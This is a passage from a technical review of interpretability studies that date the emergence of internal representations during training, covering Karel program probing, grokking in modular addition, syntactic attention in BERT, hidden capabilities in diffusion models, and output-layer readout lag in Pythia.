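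The high probe scores in the first phase are misleading. About a fifth of the way through training, the model wrote the same program of nine pickMarker instructions whatever grids it received. That program never moves the robot, so a probe can read every answer from the starting grid. Because the probe's examples come from the model's own programs, the probe's task changes from one checkpoint to the next. A researcher who dated the representation to when the probe's score first crossed a threshold could choose a time when the model was still writing useless programs. Using a fixed set of programs at all checkpoints would avoid this.

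In the second half of training, semantic content and the share of correct programs rose together. A linear regression of one on the other gave an R² of 0.904 for the linear probe, 0.886 for the probe with one hidden layer, and 0.821 for the probe with two. The reported p-values correspond to nine checkpoints.

A correlation like this can't show which came first. If two quantities both rise in a straight line, R² is 1 regardless of which passes its threshold earlier. The two curves are also scored differently, one on single states and the other on whole programs. If a program has six instructions and errors are independent, the share of correct programs rises from 25% to 92.4% when the share of correct instructions rises only from 79% to 99%. Part of the steep climb in the last phase may therefore come from scoring whole programs.

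In the second phase, the share of correct programs began to rise while semantic content was falling. The model's programs also became much more varied in that phase, which made the probe's task harder, so the fall doesn't show that the model was losing information about the robot or that competence came first.

### Changing what the instructions mean

A probe could score well even if the model doesn't represent the robot at all. The hidden state may hold only the starting grids and a list of the instructions written so far, and the probe, which trains on the true states, could learn to carry out the instructions itself. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis. Random-label control tasks can't test it, because random labels remove the rules for how each instruction changes the state.

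Their control gives the five instructions new meanings, chosen from what Karel can already do. They then run the model's programs again under the new meanings, from the same starting grids, and label each hidden state with the resulting robot state. They fit a new probe of the same design to these labels and compare its score with the original probe's. The language model plays no part in these steps, so both probes read the same hidden states.

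Jin and Rinard used two sets of new meanings. "Flip" only exchanges left and right turns, while "adversarial" changes every instruction.

| Instruction | What the robot does under flip | What the robot does under adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| move | advances one square | turns left |
| turnRight | turns left | advances one square |
| turnLeft | turns right | turns right |
| putMarker | adds a marker | turns left |
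| pickMarker | removes a marker | turns right |

For example, a robot might run the program turnRight, move, turnLeft, move on a grid without obstacles. It starts facing north at (0, 0), where the first number counts squares east and the second counts squares north.

| After | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| turnRight | east, (0, 0) | west, (0, 0) | north, (0, 1) |
| move | east, (1, 0) | west, (−1, 0) | west, (0, 1) |
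| turnLeft | north, (1, 0) | north, (−1, 0) | north, (0, 1) |
| move | north, (1, 1) | north, (−1, 1) | west, (0, 1) |

A probe with access to the list of instructions could learn to produce any of the three columns, while one with access only to the robot's original state would have to convert it. For flip this is fairly easy, because the path mirrors the original unless an obstacle blocks one of the two paths.

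The original state may not contain enough information to determine the adversarial state. Under the original meanings, turnRight followed by turnLeft returns a north-facing robot to the state it started in, and so does putMarker followed by pickMarker. Under the adversarial meanings, the first pair moves the robot one square north and turns it east, while the second pair leaves it where it was. A probe given only the original state could not distinguish these outcomes.

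The scores at the end of training, for the current state, were as follows.

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

All the probes did worse with the new meanings. Jin and Rinard conclude that the hidden states contain more than a record of instructions, and that the probe's own learning can't explain the whole score.

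The control also removes the misleading scores from the babbling phase, when probes for the original and flipped states did about equally well. The gap between their scores was still around zero in the second phase and became clearly positive around the start of the third. By this measure, the representation appeared at about the time the share of correct programs began to rise steeply. The checkpoints were 4,000 steps apart, so either change could have come a few thousand steps before the other without being detected.

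### How much of the work the probe does

The level of a probe's score is a poor guide to what the model has learned. Training did not teach the model the adversarial meanings, yet the largest probe recovered the adversarial states with a score of 76.1%. It scored 83.1% for the state two instructions earlier, almost as high as the 85.4% for the original state. The probe must have computed much of this itself, probably from traces of the instructions, and could have done the same for the original states.

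Only the gap is evidence of what the model contributes, and the gap under flip was just 1.7 points for the largest probe and 5.9 for the linear one. These figures may understate the model's contribution, since a probe can derive most flipped states from the original ones. The control can therefore rule out that the probe does all the computation, but it doesn't measure how much the model does.

The argument also assumes that both sets of meanings are equally easy to learn from a record of instructions. This is plausible for flip, which treats left and right alike, but not for adversarial. Two of the five instructions turn the robot under the original meanings, and four do under the adversarial ones. A probe given only the starting direction could therefore guess the direction after one random instruction with 60% accuracy under the original meanings but only 40% under the adversarial ones.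 Some of the adversarial gap would probably appear even if the hidden state contained only a record of the instructions.

Another experiment by Jin and Rinard adds to this doubt. They replaced the final grids in the prompt with empty ones and fed the model the programs that had produced the original grids. For the state one instruction earlier, the largest probe scored 82.5% with the original meanings, 82.4% with flip and 77.7% with adversarial. The linear probe scored 60.5%, 59.8% and 51.5%. Jin and Rinard take the adversarial gap as evidence that the model still interprets programs in this unfamiliar setting, and attribute the small flip gap to how easily a probe can mirror the original path.

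But the same pattern would appear if the model's states only recorded the instructions and the adversarial meanings were harder for a probe to learn. After three instructions, the linear probe's adversarial gap was 21 points for direction, 4 for position and 0 for obstacles. The gap was therefore largest for the feature that the new meanings make least predictable. Training the same probes directly on the starting grids and the list of instructions would settle this, because any gap they showed could not come from the model.

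The flip gap in the main experiment is therefore the better evidence. For the linear probe, the gap grew with the share of correct programs (R² = 0.869 over the second half of training), but it is small and comes from a single training run.

An earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of Meaning in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), reported a more striking result. It used a million programs of one to eight instructions, and its linear probe predicted only the robot's direction. The probe's accuracy started at chance (25%) and rose "in lockstep" with the share of correct programs (R² = 0.968). With the adversarial meanings, the probe barely beat chance on past states. The objection about difficulty applies even more strongly here, because direction was the only feature and linear probes are poor at adding up turns.

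### Whether the model uses the states

Even a perfect version of this control would not show whether the model uses the robot's state to choose an instruction. Redefining the instructions changes the probe's labels but not the model's computation. The score would drop in the same way if later layers ignored the robot's state, as with the unused world model that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg constructed. Averaging over layers makes the measurement even weaker evidence of use, because no component of the model receives that average as input.

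In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve*, Rinard calls it an open question whether the language model uses its internal model of the grid to solve the task. He says the results are consistent with this, but "our experiments are not designed to answer this next question."

Jin and Rinard also probed for the robot's state one and two instructions ahead, and they suggest that the model encodes what it "intends" to say. The largest probe scored 79.2% at one instruction ahead and 77.3% at two. A baseline that predicted no change from the true current state scored 83.9% and 75.6%, so the probe beat it only at two instructions ahead, by 1.7 points. The comparison is demanding because the baseline was given the exact current state. But the prompt also contains the final grids, and near the end of a program a probe could get the future state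 from those.

A model can also encode information about its future output without using it to produce that output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that hidden states in language models writing rhyming couplets encode future tokens. However, patching the hidden state at the line break affected the rhyme in only one of three large models, Gemma-3-27B. The other two kept relying on the last word of the first line.

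A comparable test for Karel would edit the robot's direction in the hidden state. If the robot faces east and has to go north, the next instruction should be turnLeft. If an edit makes the hidden state represent west instead, a model that uses the direction should write turnRight. As in Othello-GPT, the edit might have to cover several layers.

Related work shows that such tests are feasible for programs. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a transformer trained to find the value of a variable through a chain of assignments, such as a = 5 followed by b = a. Its training also had three phases, and accuracy rose from 56% to 99% in the last. The researchers changed the number at the start of the chain and used interchange interventions to trace which internal components carried it to the output.

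In a later thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language* (2024), Jin puts the generation of the training data and the steps of a probing experiment into a single causal model. Intervening on how the data are generated can then trace a hidden variable's influence into the model's representations. This strengthens the case that the model learned the states from its training text, but Jin's conclusion that language models are "latent concept learners" is about what they acquire, not what they use to write a program. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) likewise cites the Karel study for recovering execution states with probes, and discusses causal analyses separately.

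## Modular addition, grammar in BERT and hidden capabilities dated by intervention

Jin and Rinard followed a probe through training but did not test whether their model used the information the probe decoded. Three other studies dated an internal change by its effect on behaviour. One ablated parts of a network's output at successive checkpoints, another changed the training, and the third edited internal variables to elicit abilities that ordinary prompts did not.

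### Adding numbers on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested on the rest. The networks soon answered every training example correctly, but their test accuracy stayed low. After about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

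Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's algorithm from its weights and activations. The network places the numbers around a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles. For a frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines them using two identities from trigonometry:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

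sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb

It then scores each possible answer c by cos w(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

For example, 50 + 80 = 130, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. With k = 14, the angles of 50 and 80 are 70.1 and 328.1 degrees. They add up to 398.2 degrees, which is 38.2 degrees past a full turn. The number 17 also has an angle of 38.2 degrees, so it scores 1.

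One frequency is not enough to single out 17, because 25 has an angle of 35.0 degrees and scores 0.998. 17 still scores 1 with k = 35, but 25 scores −0.990. The network adds up the scores from five key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, 17 would score 5 and 25 only 1.4.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues used this algorithm to measure progress at earlier checkpoints. A Fourier transform over all pairs of inputs splits the network's output scores z into a constant part, the waves at the key frequencies, and everything else:

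z = z₀ + z_key + z_rest

Restricted loss is the prediction error after ablating z_rest, and it measures how well the network would do with the key frequencies alone. Excluded loss is the error on the training examples after ablating z_key, and it measures how much the network's correct answers on those examples depend on the key frequencies.

The two measures divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
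|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat, low | flat, high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the second phase, training and test accuracy hardly change, but the rise in excluded loss shows that the network's correct training answers depend increasingly on the key frequencies. Test accuracy stays low because the memorised part of the output still adds wrong scores for pairs the network hasn't seen. It jumps only later, once weight decay has removed the memorised part.

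Many ablations can't show that a network uses a variable until the network can do the task. Excluded loss avoids this problem because Nanda and colleagues measured it on training examples, which the network already answered correctly by about epoch 1,400. They could therefore detect causal use thousands of epochs before the network generalised.

Restricted loss is weaker evidence because the Fourier transform pools the outputs for all pairs, including the memorised ones. Suppose a network had only memorised the training pairs and gave random answers elsewhere. Its correct answers would contain a trace of every frequency, and filtering could spread that trace to pairs the network had never seen. The trace would be about 3% as strong as the memorised scores, so restricted loss would stay high, as it did in the first phase. Accuracy after the same filtering is easier to inflate because it doesn't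 depend on how strong the scores are.

Both ablations act on the output scores, so they don't show when each layer acquired its part of the algorithm. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), which also studies modular addition, treats the usefulness of the representation and the recovery of the readout as separate quantities.

### Dependence on a known mechanism

The key frequencies are those the finished network uses. Four other training runs produced different sets of three or four frequencies, so a researcher can't choose the right set in advance. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive such measures from a completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. A temporary circuit that used other frequencies could therefore go unnoticed. Nanda and colleagues also computed excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and took the highest value,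 which gave broadly similar results. But this still relies on the assumption that the network uses frequencies.

Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, showed how much the date depends on such assumptions. Sivasankar trained 60 two-layer transformers to multiply numbers modulo a prime. Every nonzero number is then a power of some fixed number g, and multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents:

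gⁱ · gʲ = gⁱ⁺ʲ

Sivasankar averaged each hidden unit's activity over all inputs with the same answer and found the wave that best fit these averages. The measure was the share of units with the same best-fitting wave, adjusted for chance. Sivasankar computed it once with the answers ordered by exponent and once with them in numerical order.

For the prime 97, the measure with exponents reached the threshold and stayed there for 500 steps in 19 of 20 networks. In 17 of the 19, this happened before grokking, and the average lead was 1,237 steps. With numerical order, only 11 networks reached the threshold, on average 1,327 steps after grokking. The onset measured from the same activations can therefore fall before or after generalisation depending on the order used, much as the result for Othello-GPT depended on the choice between colour and relative labels.

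Untrained networks already scored higher with exponents, which gave exponents an advantage at a fixed threshold. When Sivasankar instead required an equal rise above the untrained level, exponents still came first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each prime.

Sivasankar also found that the time at which the units came to share a wave correlated only weakly with the time of grokking (rank correlation 0.18). Sivasankar withdrew an earlier version's claim that the shared waves cause grokking. Memorisation preceded grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and its average lead was longer than the wave measure's. Appearing before grokking is therefore weak evidence that a measure has detected the generalising circuit. This objection is less serious for excluded loss, which falls during memorisation and rises only afterwards.

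Excluded loss still doesn't prove that the network had to form this circuit to generalise. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network without weight decay, excluded loss did not rise and the network did not generalise. This links the rise in excluded loss to generalisation, but weight decay affects all the weights, including those that store memorised answers. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) similarly argues that existing methods of speeding up grokking can't test whether the formation of a particular structure sets the delay, because they don't target any particular structure.

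### Attention to grammatical neighbours in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did target a particular structure. They trained BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words in a text, and studied attention heads that focus on grammatically related words. In "builds ugly nests", for example, "ugly" depends on "nests", which grammarians call its parent, and "nests" depends on its own parent, "builds".

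Chen and colleagues measured this structure by finding, for each attention head and each word, the other word with the largest attention weight to or from it. For each type of grammatical relation, they chose the head for which this other word was most often the correct parent. The score is the share of words whose parent can be correctly identified from these heads. The method selects heads but fits no weights, so it has much less room to memorise than an ordinary probe.

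They measured competence with BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contains a grammatical sentence, such as "These patients do respect themselves", and an ungrammatical one, such as the same sentence with "himself". The network is correct if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

Chen and colleagues dated each change by the point where its curve f bends upwards most sharply:

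onset = the step t that maximises [f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. In all three training runs, the attention score bent first and grammatical accuracy second. Both changes fell within a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

This definition avoids an arbitrary threshold, but it dates the point of greatest acceleration, not the first appearance of either property. Grammatical accuracy may already have been rising slowly before that point. The order of the two changes also can't show that the attention pattern caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the attention score and grammatical accuracy across 25 fully trained BERT networks that differed only in their random seeds.

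### Suppressing and promoting the structure

To test whether the network needs this attention pattern to learn grammar, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

L = L_words + λ Σ γ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

L_words is the usual loss for predicting hidden words, and the sum runs over all pairs of grammatically related words. For each pair, γ is the largest attention weight any head gives in one direction plus the largest in the other. A positive λ penalises attention between related words, and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages of three runs after 100,000 steps. The researchers trained each network further on GLUE, a set of language tasks.

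| Training | Word-prediction loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attention pattern suppressed | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Attention pattern promoted | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing the attention pattern lowered grammatical accuracy from 24 points above guessing to 17 and removed its sudden rise. Because about 70% of the margin over guessing remained, Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern is necessary for the development of grammatical abilities overstates what the average score shows. They acknowledge that the network eventually finds other ways to represent some of these abilities.

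Promotion didn't raise grammatical accuracy after 100,000 steps, so a stronger attention pattern isn't enough to improve it. The promoted network was much worse at predicting words and on GLUE, but its grammatical accuracy didn't fall, so general damage doesn't automatically lower the BLiMP score. This weakens the objection that the penalty in the suppression experiment simply produced a worse network, although promotion might have helped grammar enough to offset the damage.

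Some of the loss in grammatical accuracy may come from a more specific side effect, which is harder to rule out. Related words are often close together, so penalising attention between them also discourages attention to nearby words. In the suppressed network, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. Penalising attention between unrelated words at the same distances would help separate this effect from the loss of attention between related words.

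Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may affect a property closely associated with the attention pattern. Their best reply is an experiment that varied how long they suppressed the pattern. When they stopped early, the pattern appeared sooner and more strongly than in ordinary training. Longer suppression delayed and weakened it, and with long enough suppression it didn't appear at all. Whenever the pattern appeared, grammatical accuracy rose afterwards. This makes a coincidence in timing less likely, but the penalty could also be delaying another factor that causes the rise in accuracy.

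### Why editing one checkpoint can't show developmental need

Ablating a structure at one checkpoint tests whether the network's output depends on it at that point in training. Whether the network needed the structure to learn an ability is a separate question, about what would have happened in a training run without it. A network may have needed a structure during learning that its output no longer depends on, or it may now depend on a structure even though it could have learned the ability without it.

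A structure may help a network learn and then become unnecessary, so that ablating it in the finished network has no effect. Chen and colleagues compare this to the human tailbone, and cite evidence that neurons specialised for particular image classes are needed only early in training. Conversely, other components may adapt to a structure's presence, so that ablating it harms the finished network even though a network trained without it would have learned the task equally well.

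Changing the training tests whether a network needs a structure in order to learn, because the network has a chance to learn another way. Each condition requires a new training run, and the change can introduce side effects at every training step. Ablation is still needed to test whether the trained network uses the structure, because a structure that was necessary for learning may no longer be in use.

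Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, reached different conclusions from the two kinds of intervention. They found that the rise of grammatical attention also precedes an improvement on BLiMP in GPT-2 and Pythia models, but they mainly studied how well a model's word probabilities predict human reading times. This fit improves early in training, peaks around the time specialised attention heads form, and then declines.

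If the specialised heads directly caused the decline, ablating them should have improved the fit, but the results were mixed, with improvement only in some models and at some checkpoints. When Aoyama and Wilcox used a training penalty to suppress the formation of such heads, the decline became smaller. They conclude that the heads' formation changes what the model learns afterwards, so ablating individual heads later does not undo the effect.

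### A predecessor that was not a prerequisite

A training intervention can also show that an earlier change was not needed for a later one. Induction heads are attention heads that continue repeated sequences. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is A, they make B more likely. They form suddenly early in training, and some researchers took this as the point where language models begin to learn a wide range of tasks from examples in the prompt.

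*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a billion-parameter language model and ignoring its errors on tokens that an induction head could predict. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, though they stayed in the input. The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and by the end of training its accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinary model's.

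The researchers then gave both models 34 tasks whose answers require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after five examples. The modified model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary one 20.6%. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, the modified model scored 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at similar points in training, so it doesn't seem to depend on induction heads forming suddenly.

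To control for the loss of training signal, Şahin and colleagues also trained a third model for 5,000 steps while ignoring the same number of tokens, chosen at random. It repeated random sequences with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the modified one. The experiment doesn't rule out a smaller role for copying, since some weak induction heads remained. The main comparison also used only one training run per condition.

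### Drawing out small blue circles

A network may also have an ability that ordinary prompts do not elicit. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) looked for such abilities in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. They trained the models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training images. They used a separate classifier to identify the colour and size of the results.

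The model receives the requested colour and size as numbers, which an embedding module turns into a vector h. Park and colleagues edited this vector at successive checkpoints:

h′ = h + α·h_blue − β·h_large

Here h_blue and h_large are the parts of h along the directions for a strong blue and a large size, so the edit strengthens blue and weakens large. In a second method, which they call overprompting, they left the internal vector unchanged and specified a more intense blue than in the ordinary prompt.

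Both methods produced small blue circles consistently from about step 6,000 in all five training runs. Ordinary prompts worked only from about step 8,000, and in some runs they never did. Park and colleagues conclude that the model learned to combine the concepts before it could do so in response to ordinary prompts.

Neither method worked at much earlier checkpoints, which suggests that the edits don't supply the whole ability. Unlike restricted loss, the method doesn't rely on a finished mechanism, because the directions come from the checkpoint under study. However, researchers need to know which concepts to look for.

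The lead of about 2,000 steps is hard to interpret because the special methods had more chances to succeed. Park and colleagues tried 16 combinations of α and β for the edit. For overprompting, they tried five intensities of blue and reported the best result. Choosing the best of several attempts can make the measured onset earlier, though it can't turn a complete failure into nearly perfect accuracy.

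The model may also have had only part of the ability at step 6,000. If it responded to the ordinary request with a colour slightly too close to red, a request for a more intense blue could push the result across the classifier's boundary. This would show that the requested colour already shifted the colour of small circles in the right direction, but not that the model could produce the requested shade.

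Park and colleagues suggest that the model later learns to connect the input to concepts it can already combine. To test this, they put the embedding module from the final checkpoint into earlier ones. In some runs, ordinary prompts then produced small blue circles at about the time the edits began to work. In other runs they did not, so this explanation may not hold for every run. Changing the output layer's learning rate is another way to test whether a connection to the output develops late, rather than the representation.

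*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) also transplants later weights into earlier checkpoints, using a task in which a language model must name the recipient of something rather than the giver. At the checkpoint where performance is worst, well below chance, the model already promotes the giver's name, which the prompt repeats, but the computation that later suppresses it is still weak. Replacing the outputs of selected heads tests whether those heads hurt performance at that checkpoint, while the transplant tests whether adding the later computation would help.

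Most of the evidence for hidden capabilities comes from images of 32 by 32 pixels with two or three controlled properties. Park and colleagues also trained a model on photographs of celebrities, leaving out women with hats. Edits began to produce women with hats at around step 500,000, but ordinary prompts still had not done so when training ended at two million steps, so the length of any delay is unknown.

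## Subject-verb agreement in Pythia and the late output layer

Park and colleagues looked for a connection that develops late at a network's input. A similar delay could occur at a language model's output layer, which training also has to build. In *Learning to Read Out*, Matteo He and colleagues examine whether this delay makes models appear to learn some abilities later than their hidden states suggest. Their main example is subject-verb agreement, which requires "the keys are" but "the key is". They used the Pythia models, whose public checkpoints include step 0, every power of two up to step 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000.

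### Two changing factors in every score

The output layer has one row of weights, w_v, for each token v. The token's score is the dot product of that row and the last hidden state h:

ℓ_v = h · w_v

Training changes both factors. If the hidden state changes by Δh between two checkpoints and the row by Δw_v, the score changes by

Δℓ_v = Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v

The first term is the effect of changing only the hidden state, and the second is the effect of changing only the output layer. The third is zero unless both have changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that h and w_v both change from (1, 0) to (1, 1). The score rises from 1 to 2, but the first two terms are zero, so neither change alone would have raised it.

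The choice between two verbs depends on the difference between their scores, the margin:

m = h · (w_are − w_is)

A positive margin means that "are" has the higher score. He et al. define native expression as the share of prompts on which the model gives the correct verb the higher score. Availability is the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the subject's number from the same hidden state. The two can differ because the probe learns its direction from labelled examples, while the model can only use the difference between its output rows for the two verbs.

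### Probe accuracy and verb choice at step 512

The simplest test uses 320 prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", which combine 20 nouns, each in the singular and plural, with eight phrases. In Pythia-6.9B, the probe was close to perfect by step 512, while the model's choice between "is" and "are" was at chance.

The table gives results for several tasks, obtained with a slightly different linear probe. In the mixed set, the second noun can be singular or plural and the verbs vary. The relative clause set has prompts such as "The author that admires the senators". In the reflexive set, the target is "herself" or "himself" after a name, and the probe predicts gender.

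| Model and task | Probe, step 0 | Probe, step 512 | Model's choice, step 512 | Model's choice, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple | 60% | 93% | 50% | 100% |
| 6.9B, mixed | 43% | 95% | 49% | 90% |
| 1B, simple | 45% | 97% | 50% | 100% |
| 1B, mixed | 53% | 98% | 48% | 93% |
| 1B, relative clause | 56% | 100% | 22% | 55% |
| 6.9B, reflexive | 60% | 63% | 48% | 90% |

In the simple set, the second noun is always singular, so a probe could succeed by detecting a plural noun anywhere in the prompt. In the mixed set, the two nouns differ in number in 966 of 2,000 prompts, so a probe that read only the second noun would score about 50%.

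Four controls test other explanations for the probe's success on the simple set.

| Control | What it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at step 0 | whether number is decodable before training | 60% in 6.9B, 45% in 1B |
| Probe on prompt tokens only | whether the words alone reveal the answer | near chance |
| Probe on random numbers | whether the classifier can fit unrelated inputs | near chance |
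| Probe with shuffled labels | whether it can predict arbitrary labels | below 56% |

The prompt-token control fails because He and colleagues put all prompts with the same subject noun in either the fitting data or the test data, never both. Memorising that "keys" is plural does not help a probe classify "books". A probe on the hidden state can succeed only if that state marks plural subjects in a way that carries over to new nouns.

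The step-0 control rules out some other tasks. When the model had to name the recipient in a sentence about two people, a probe already scored 93% at step 0, so most of the early gap on that task is not evidence of learning. The reflexive set passes the step-0 control but shows no clear lead. By step 2,000, the probe scored 85% and the model 90%, although the model's score also covers prompts that test number instead of gender.

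For agreement, the probe was clearly ahead of the model's choices, but by an uncertain number of steps. On the simple and mixed sets, the model's choices had improved by step 1,000, the first public checkpoint after step 512, so the probe could have been several hundred steps ahead or only a few. Measuring the lead more precisely would require a new training run with more frequent checkpoints.

### What a score of 50% can hide

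Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested Pythia-1B and ten training runs of Pythia-410M on similar sentences. At steps 256 and 512, the models scored at chance because they always preferred the singular verb, not because they were guessing. The researchers also counted a pair of sentences as correct only if the model chose the right verb for both the singular and the plural subject. By this measure, no model reached 2% by step 512, but Pythia-1B reached 99% by step 2,000.

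A constant preference for one verb form can hide information that the output already contains. Suppose the margin in favour of "are" is −3 after singular subjects and −1 after plural ones. The model chooses "is" every time and scores 50%, although the margin separates the two kinds of subject perfectly. A probe on the same hidden state could score 100% by using the same direction and adding an offset of 2. Pythia's output layer has no offset, so the model has to correct for the preference in some other way.

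The gap at step 512 may therefore come from a wrong direction, a missing offset, or both. Only a wrong direction would mean that the subject's number hasn't reached the token scores. Comparing the average margin after singular and plural subjects at each checkpoint would help distinguish these causes. Fitting a decoder to the token scores as well as the hidden states would also help.

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and scored each kind of sentence separately. The models first favoured whichever verb form was more frequent in the training text, preferring "is" to "are" but "admire" to "admires". Between about steps 128 and 512, they began to match the form of "be" to the nearest noun. Accuracy rose for plural subjects when no other noun, or another plural noun, came before the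 verb, and fell for singular subjects followed by a plural noun. Average accuracy over all sentences hid much of this change.

Matching the nearest noun would also give 50% on the simple set, because the nearest noun is always singular. It may explain the 22% on relative clauses too, since after "The author that admires the senators" it would lead a model to choose "like" instead of "likes". A score so far below chance means the model's errors are systematic, so its output probably already depended on number, but on the number of the wrong noun.

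The probe's perfect score on relative clauses is also weaker evidence than it seems. The verb inside the clause agrees with the subject, so "admires" marks the subject as singular, and the prompts use only six such verbs. A probe could learn to recognise their singular and plural forms without connecting them to the subject. A probe on the untrained Pythia-6.9B scored 73% on the same prompts.

### Decoding with another checkpoint's output layer

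To separate the two factors in a score, He and colleagues took a hidden state from one checkpoint and decoded it with the output layer from another. This swap measures the second term of the decomposition, h · Δw_v. For "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B's hidden state at step 1,000 favours "is" when decoded with that checkpoint's output layer and "are" when decoded with the final one. The hidden state is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the output layer.

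Over all 320 simple prompts, the final output layer raised accuracy on the step-1,000 hidden states from 80.0% to 92.5%. This seems to show that the hidden states were ahead of the output layer, but the result depends on the coordinates in which the model stores its numbers. He and colleagues rotated the final output layer W_final to match the step-1,000 output layer as closely as possible, using the rotation R that minimises

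‖W_final R − W_1000‖²

Accuracy then fell to 56.6%, well below what the model had achieved with its own output layer.

A rotation preserves the lengths of the output rows and the angles between them. If the final layer did better only because training had improved the arrangement of its rows relative to one another, the gain should have survived the rotation. The gain depends instead on how those rows line up with the hidden states' coordinates. However, the alignment fits about 50,000 rows at once and may misplace the few that matter for agreement. The original swap still shows that the final layer can extract grammatical number from many early hidden states, but it does not show that the output layer's immaturity caused the model's errors.

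Another weakness of swaps is that they can give different results for two models that behave identically. Doubling one coordinate of every hidden state and halving the matching weight in every output row leaves all of a model's scores unchanged, but it can change the scores that another checkpoint's output layer produces from those hidden states.

At step 512, where the gap was largest, swapping in output layers from other checkpoints didn't help. He and colleagues tried all of them except the final one, and even the best scored 48% or 49% on the simple and mixed sets in both models. A late output layer alone therefore doesn't explain the gap, unless it lagged in a way that none of the later layers they tried could correct. The hidden states probably had to change too, as in the example where a score rises only when both factors change.

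Swapping output layers between checkpoints gives stronger evidence of a lag in predicting ordinary text. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 output layer lowered Pythia-1B's loss by 1.50 nats on step-256 hidden states and by 0.15 nats on step-512 hidden states. A reduction of one nat, the natural-logarithm unit of loss, multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 2.7 on average. Even after rotation, the best output layer for these early states still came from a later checkpoint.

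But English made up only 2.3% of this text, and English predictions improved much less. The best swap lowered English loss by 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512. Applying the step-1,000 output layer to step-256 hidden states raised English loss by 0.73 nats. The agreement prompts are in English, so the large average gain is weak evidence about them.

The output layer's own weights were still changing a great deal at this stage. He and colleagues examined three Pythia models and found that the layer reorganised most between about steps 512 and 1,600. They also fitted probes to the output rows of Pythia-160M to identify 35 categories of words, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy was at chance at step 0, and all 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000.

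### Four small models with different learning rates

He and colleagues then tested whether how fast the output layer learns affects the gap. They trained four 31-million-parameter models from the same initial weights on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order. Three differed only in the output layer's learning rate, which was a quarter of the normal rate, normal, or four times normal. The fourth used the normal rate but halved the warmup, the early period in which the learning rate rises to its peak.

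For these models, availability and native expression refer to word frequency instead of agreement. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four frequency classes and used a probe to predict the class of the next token from the hidden state. For native expression, they took the class of the model's highest-scoring token.

| Output layer's learning rate | Gap closed by step | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
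| One quarter | 2,048 | 3.405 |
| Normal | 1,024 | 3.381 |
| Normal, half the warmup | 1,024 | 3.350 |
| Four times | 1,024 | 3.369 |

Among the three models whose output layers learned at different rates, slower learning gave a larger gap at steps 256 and 512. A faster output layer also improved early predictions. At step 128, the fastest model's loss was 1.20 nats below the normal model's and 2.08 below the slowest model's. By the end of training, the losses of all four models were within 0.06 nats of each other, so an early comparison of training methods could favour one that mainly speeds up the output layer.

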